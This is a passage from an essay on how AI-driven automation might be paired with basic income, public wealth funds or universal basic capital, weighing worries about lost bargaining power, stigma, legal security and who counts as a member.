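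Williams compares what AI companies are doing to the enclosure of English common land between about 1600 and 1800, when landowners took fields that villagers had a right to use and made them private property. The comparison is imperfect, because a website is still there after a company has copied it. The comparison fits the translator fairly well, but her claim is closer to one for damages than to one for an equal share.

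### When people can't strike

A claim is of little use to people who cannot enforce it, and workers have often enforced theirs by refusing to work. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes a common worry that a UBI would be unstable after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the point when AI and robots can do all human work. On this view, democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because workers lived close together in cities and could read, so they could more easily organise strikes if they were denied the vote. Strikes would no longer stop production if robots did the work.

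Governments might also have less reason to look after their citizens. Most states rely on taxing what people earn, so they gain when people are healthy and well educated. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) expect this reason to weaken if AI produces most of the output and most of the tax revenue. They compare the result to countries that live on oil income and need their citizens' cooperation less. AI could also make states less dependent on human police, soldiers and legal officials, who can refuse orders. Under a UBI, the state would pass money from the owners of the machines to the public, who would have nothing to withhold in return.

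*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) contains a simple model in which an elite gives the public just enough to make a revolt not worth attempting. Suppose a revolt would win the public 60 of every 100 units of output and has an even chance of success. It is worth 30 on average, so the elite hands over 30. If automated policing cuts the chance of success to one in ten, the payment drops to 6. A promise made during a crisis isn't credible, because the elite can go back on its word once the danger passes. The elite can commit itself only by giving up some power, for example through voting rights or social rights in a constitution.

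Nobody in this model shares wealth out of conviction, so it is too bleak a description of real welfare states. But it is a good argument for acting early, because the public can probably get better terms while employers still need people's work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) similarly recommends passing taxes on AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. Oil wealth offers some support for this, since Norway and Alaska already had elected governments when they found oil, and both still use the proceeds for the public.

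### Expendable people and generous elites

A job gives people security as well as pay, because somebody else depends on what they do. Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, bases her objection to UBI on this. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, Bryson (2025) writes that people who live on payments and have no place in the economy become "expendable, at least in the eyes of tyrants", and that a government that runs short of money can stop paying them. She would rather raise minimum wages and enforce decent employment conditions, so that more people have money to hire one another. That could work while employers still want human workers, but if a machine can do the job more cheaply, a higher minimum wage gives employers more reason to use the machine.

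The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reject UBI in *Power and Progress* (2023). In a passage quoted in Michael Roberts's review, they object that a UBI costs more than targeted programmes and does less, and that people are more satisfied when they feel they are contributing. They also think that it accepts the business elite's view of itself as the talented people who "should generously finance the rest", which pacifies everyone else and makes differences in status worse. They would rather steer AI towards tools that make workers more useful, and create more good jobs.

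Their point about cost is weak in a country that can tax the money back from people who don't need it. Acemoglu prefers a negative income tax in the World Economic Forum's *Why Universal Basic Income might not be the answer* (2019), but that can leave everyone with the same income as a UBI if the rates match. Their point about contributing is stronger, and it fits the experiment in which Rohingya refugees gained more from paid work than from cash. The American trial gave no sign that cash pacifies people, though it was a weak test because the payments were temporary and private.

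The objection about status applies to a payment that people see as generosity from AI companies, and much less to one they see as a return on something they own. Ownership might also help with a related worry. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which describes UBI as part of the standard answer to mass unemployment, warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste, in which ordinary people have no way to rise. If human work had no market value, someone living on a UBI could get rich only by saving part of it.

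### Do people have to be useful to be supported?

Trammell and Ho think the dependence objection may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour earns little, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. These transfers last partly because taxpayers enforce them on one another. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others fund the legal system that makes him pay, because they would face the same punishment if they stopped.

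The elderly are only a partly reassuring example. Pensioners used to work, and today's workers expect to become pensioners, so a worker who supports pensions is partly insuring herself. Someone who owns a lot of robots has little reason to expect to need a UBI. Disabled people who have never been able to work are a better comparison. Their benefits show that a society can support people for decades without their doing paid work in return. But they are a minority in mostly working populations, and the dependence objection concerns a country where most adults don't work.

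*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, hopes AI leaders will realise they need customers with enough money to buy what AI produces. This motive is weaker than it sounds, because a company that pays $100 in tax and gets the same $100 back in sales has given its products away. It would do better if other companies paid the tax and its customers received the money. Owners might still prefer a UBI to unrest, but then the payment depends on how much unrest they fear.

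### From charity to control over machines

Trammell and Ho arrange proposals for sharing the gains by how much control they give people over capital.

People would be most dependent under philanthropy, where they would rely on robot owners expecting one another to give away some of their income every year. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that. Under a UBI, citizens can influence companies only by electing the politicians who tax and regulate them. With a public wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves, so they can vote and collect dividends without going through the state.

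At the other end, each person would own valuable machines fitted with a "kill switch" that could redirect them, turn them off or destroy them. People could then switch off some of the capital, as strikers withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks if governments did it badly. They use it to illustrate what direct control over capital would mean.

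Owning shares directly might not give citizens much more influence. If 340 million Americans owned half the stock of the AI companies in equal parts, each of them would have one vote in 680 million. A public fund could cast all those votes together. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a plan in which a seven-member commission would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that harm the public. The President would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This would protect citizens from the companies, but citizens would depend on the government as much as before.

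Shares in people's own names offer some protection from the government too. A government that can stop a UBI can also confiscate shares, but courts usually protect property more strongly than benefits, and every other shareholder has a reason to object.

Even if owning capital makes people safer, the government could pay them cash and let them buy capital themselves. Trammell and Ho compare giving people capital instead of cash to giving poor people food stamps instead of money. With cash, one person could buy voting shares, another could buy a family farm, and a third could buy none and trust that the next payment will arrive.

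They give three reasons why the state might hand out capital instead:

- **People may save too little or invest badly.** Most grew up in a world where they could live on their wages and rely on the state.
- **Wide ownership may protect everyone.** If a few people controlled most of the capital, including autonomous drones, they could dominate politics.
- **The state can do some things more cheaply.** A large fund can invest in companies that small savers can't buy into, and it can vote in the interest of all its members.

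The danger of concentrated power is probably the most important of these reasons, because someone who saves prudently is still at risk if nobody else does. It is also a reason to stop people from selling their stake, as Growiec and colleagues recommend. A similar rule could protect a UBI. Trammell and Ho suggest that governments might restrict borrowing against future payments, just as the law now stops Americans from borrowing against Social Security.

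Altman has moved in this direction. According to Knight, he said in a May 2026 interview with The Atlantic that he no longer believed fixed cash payments alone would be enough, and that he favoured universal basic compute or public wealth funds.

### How the proposals compare

The table covers Calnitsky's three conditions for low stigma (uniform treatment, automatic payment and a good public image). It also shows how legally secure each payment would be and how much control people would have over the capital behind it, and includes Alaska's dividend for comparison.

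| Proposal | Treats everyone alike | Automatic payment | How supporters describe it | Legal security | Control over capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity from the owners of AI | Up to the donors | No | A gift | None | None |
| Anthropic's payments to displaced workers | No | No | Help after losing a job | As strong as the law behind it | None |
| UBI funded by taxes on AI companies | Yes | Yes | Income support or a dividend | A later legislature can cut it | Only through elections |
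| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Yes, among US citizens | Probably | A stake in AI-driven growth | Not specified | Through the state, if the fund votes its shares |
| Sanders's fund | Yes, among people in America | Probably | A return on a public resource | The fund owns the stock, but politicians could change the dividend | Through a public commission |
| Universal basic capital | Yes | Yes | Ownership | Property law | Each holder votes, if the shares carry votes |
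| Alaska's oil dividend | Yes, among residents | No, people apply each year | A share of the state's oil wealth | Legislators decide the amount each year | None directly |

A tax-funded UBI does well at reducing stigma but poorly at protecting people if politicians change their minds. Alaska's supreme court has ruled that the state's dividend depends on a yearly vote, and legislators have cut it heavily. Yet Alaska is the main example in *The Universality Argument for Basic Income*, where Santens argues that a programme for everyone becomes a right and that everyone then defends it. Universal basic capital would give people more legal security, but nobody has tried it on a large scale.

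### Compensation or membership?

Some of these payments would start when people lose work, and others would go to everyone permanently. The two kinds differ in who is entitled to them. In the automated version of the five-person economy, wages halve and income from capital grows fivefold. The person who used to earn 20 loses 10, and the person who used to earn 40 loses 20. The government could cover both losses by raising 30 from a 7.5 percent tax on capital income. But the person who had nothing before automation would still have nothing, because they lost nothing to automation.

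A 25 percent tax on capital income would instead fund a dividend of 20 for each of the five people. The gross cost is 100, more than three times as much. The person with no income now gets the same as everyone else, including a nurse whose job is safe and her child, because each person is entitled to the dividend as a member of the society.

Compensation is a good response to a sudden loss, but somebody has to verify the loss. *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 87,000 American job cuts directly attributed to AI between January and May 2026. Companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, or give another reason for layoffs that AI made possible. If a benefit depended on why someone was laid off, people might have to prove that a machine took their job. A trigger based on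 the unemployment rate avoids that problem, but claimants would still have to show that they can't find work, which is the "shameful revelation" that Jonathan Wolff objected to.

Compensation would also miss people who qualify but don't claim. Santens cites figures from New Mexico, which removed the income limit on free child care in November 2025. Of the families that then enrolled, 54 percent had already been eligible. Publicity about the change may have brought in some of them, but it seems that an income limit can keep out people who fall below it.

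A government could pay both compensation and dividends. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes a plan with safety nets that start automatically alongside dividends for citizens. The "automation dividend" that Mureithi describes is compensation despite its name, because it would tax some of the productivity gains from AI to support workers who lose out to the technology.

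### Who counts as a member?

OpenAI's fund would give a stake to all US citizens, according to Fortune (2026), while Sanders's office promises payments to "everyone in America". Limiting eligibility to citizens leaves out immigrants who have paid taxes for decades and whose writing is also in the training data. Basing it on residence includes them, but it leaves out citizens abroad and gives people a reason to move, as the lump sums seem to have done in Kenya.

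Both rules fit badly with the argument from shared knowledge. Sanders justifies the fund by appeal to "the collective knowledge of humanity", yet only people in America would get the money. A 5 percent dividend on a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American. Shared among everyone in the world, it would be about $43 each. If it went only to the poorest tenth, who live on less than about $3 a day, they would get roughly $430 each, which would raise every recipient's income by more than a third.

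Some of the people left out have contributed directly to AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an industry that relies on insecure data work in poorer countries while a few companies in richer ones capture the value. Others may lose their jobs to AI. Mureithi lists Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines as countries where many people work in outsourced customer service and data work that machines can increasingly do.

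The membership argument allows for special duties to fellow citizens, but its case for the dividend doesn't depend on what the companies trained their models on. A government that justifies the dividend by pointing to the training data needs another reason to pay only its own citizens.

Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that a UBI would have to be global if machines could do all work. No institution today could collect the tax for it. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, spread AI's economic benefits among its members, coordinate support for workers and help bring the benefits to developing countries. To encourage other governments to meet its standards, the coalition would try to make membership attractive and the disadvantages of staying out clear. This may be sensible diplomacy, but it makes the benefits depend on how a government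 behaves. If everyone is owed a share of what humanity's knowledge produces, people are still owed theirs when their government refuses to join.

### Purpose and agency

Amodei thinks that even fully solving the problem of income would not be enough, because people who lose their jobs to AI also need "meaning, purpose, and agency", which he calls "ultimately more important". He believes that society as a whole has to work out how to meet that need because policy can't address it directly, though policy can buy time by slowing job losses and supporting the people affected. He is optimistic, and observes that people still devote their lives to chess, Go and mountain climbing, although machines can do all of these better.

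He is probably too quick to conclude that policy can't affect agency. If agency includes the power to refuse a bad job or leave a bad marriage, it depends partly on whether people can count on next year's payment, and that depends heavily on the law.

Purpose is harder to provide. Researchers organised the work that helped the refugees in Bangladesh, but a UBI would not come with organised work.
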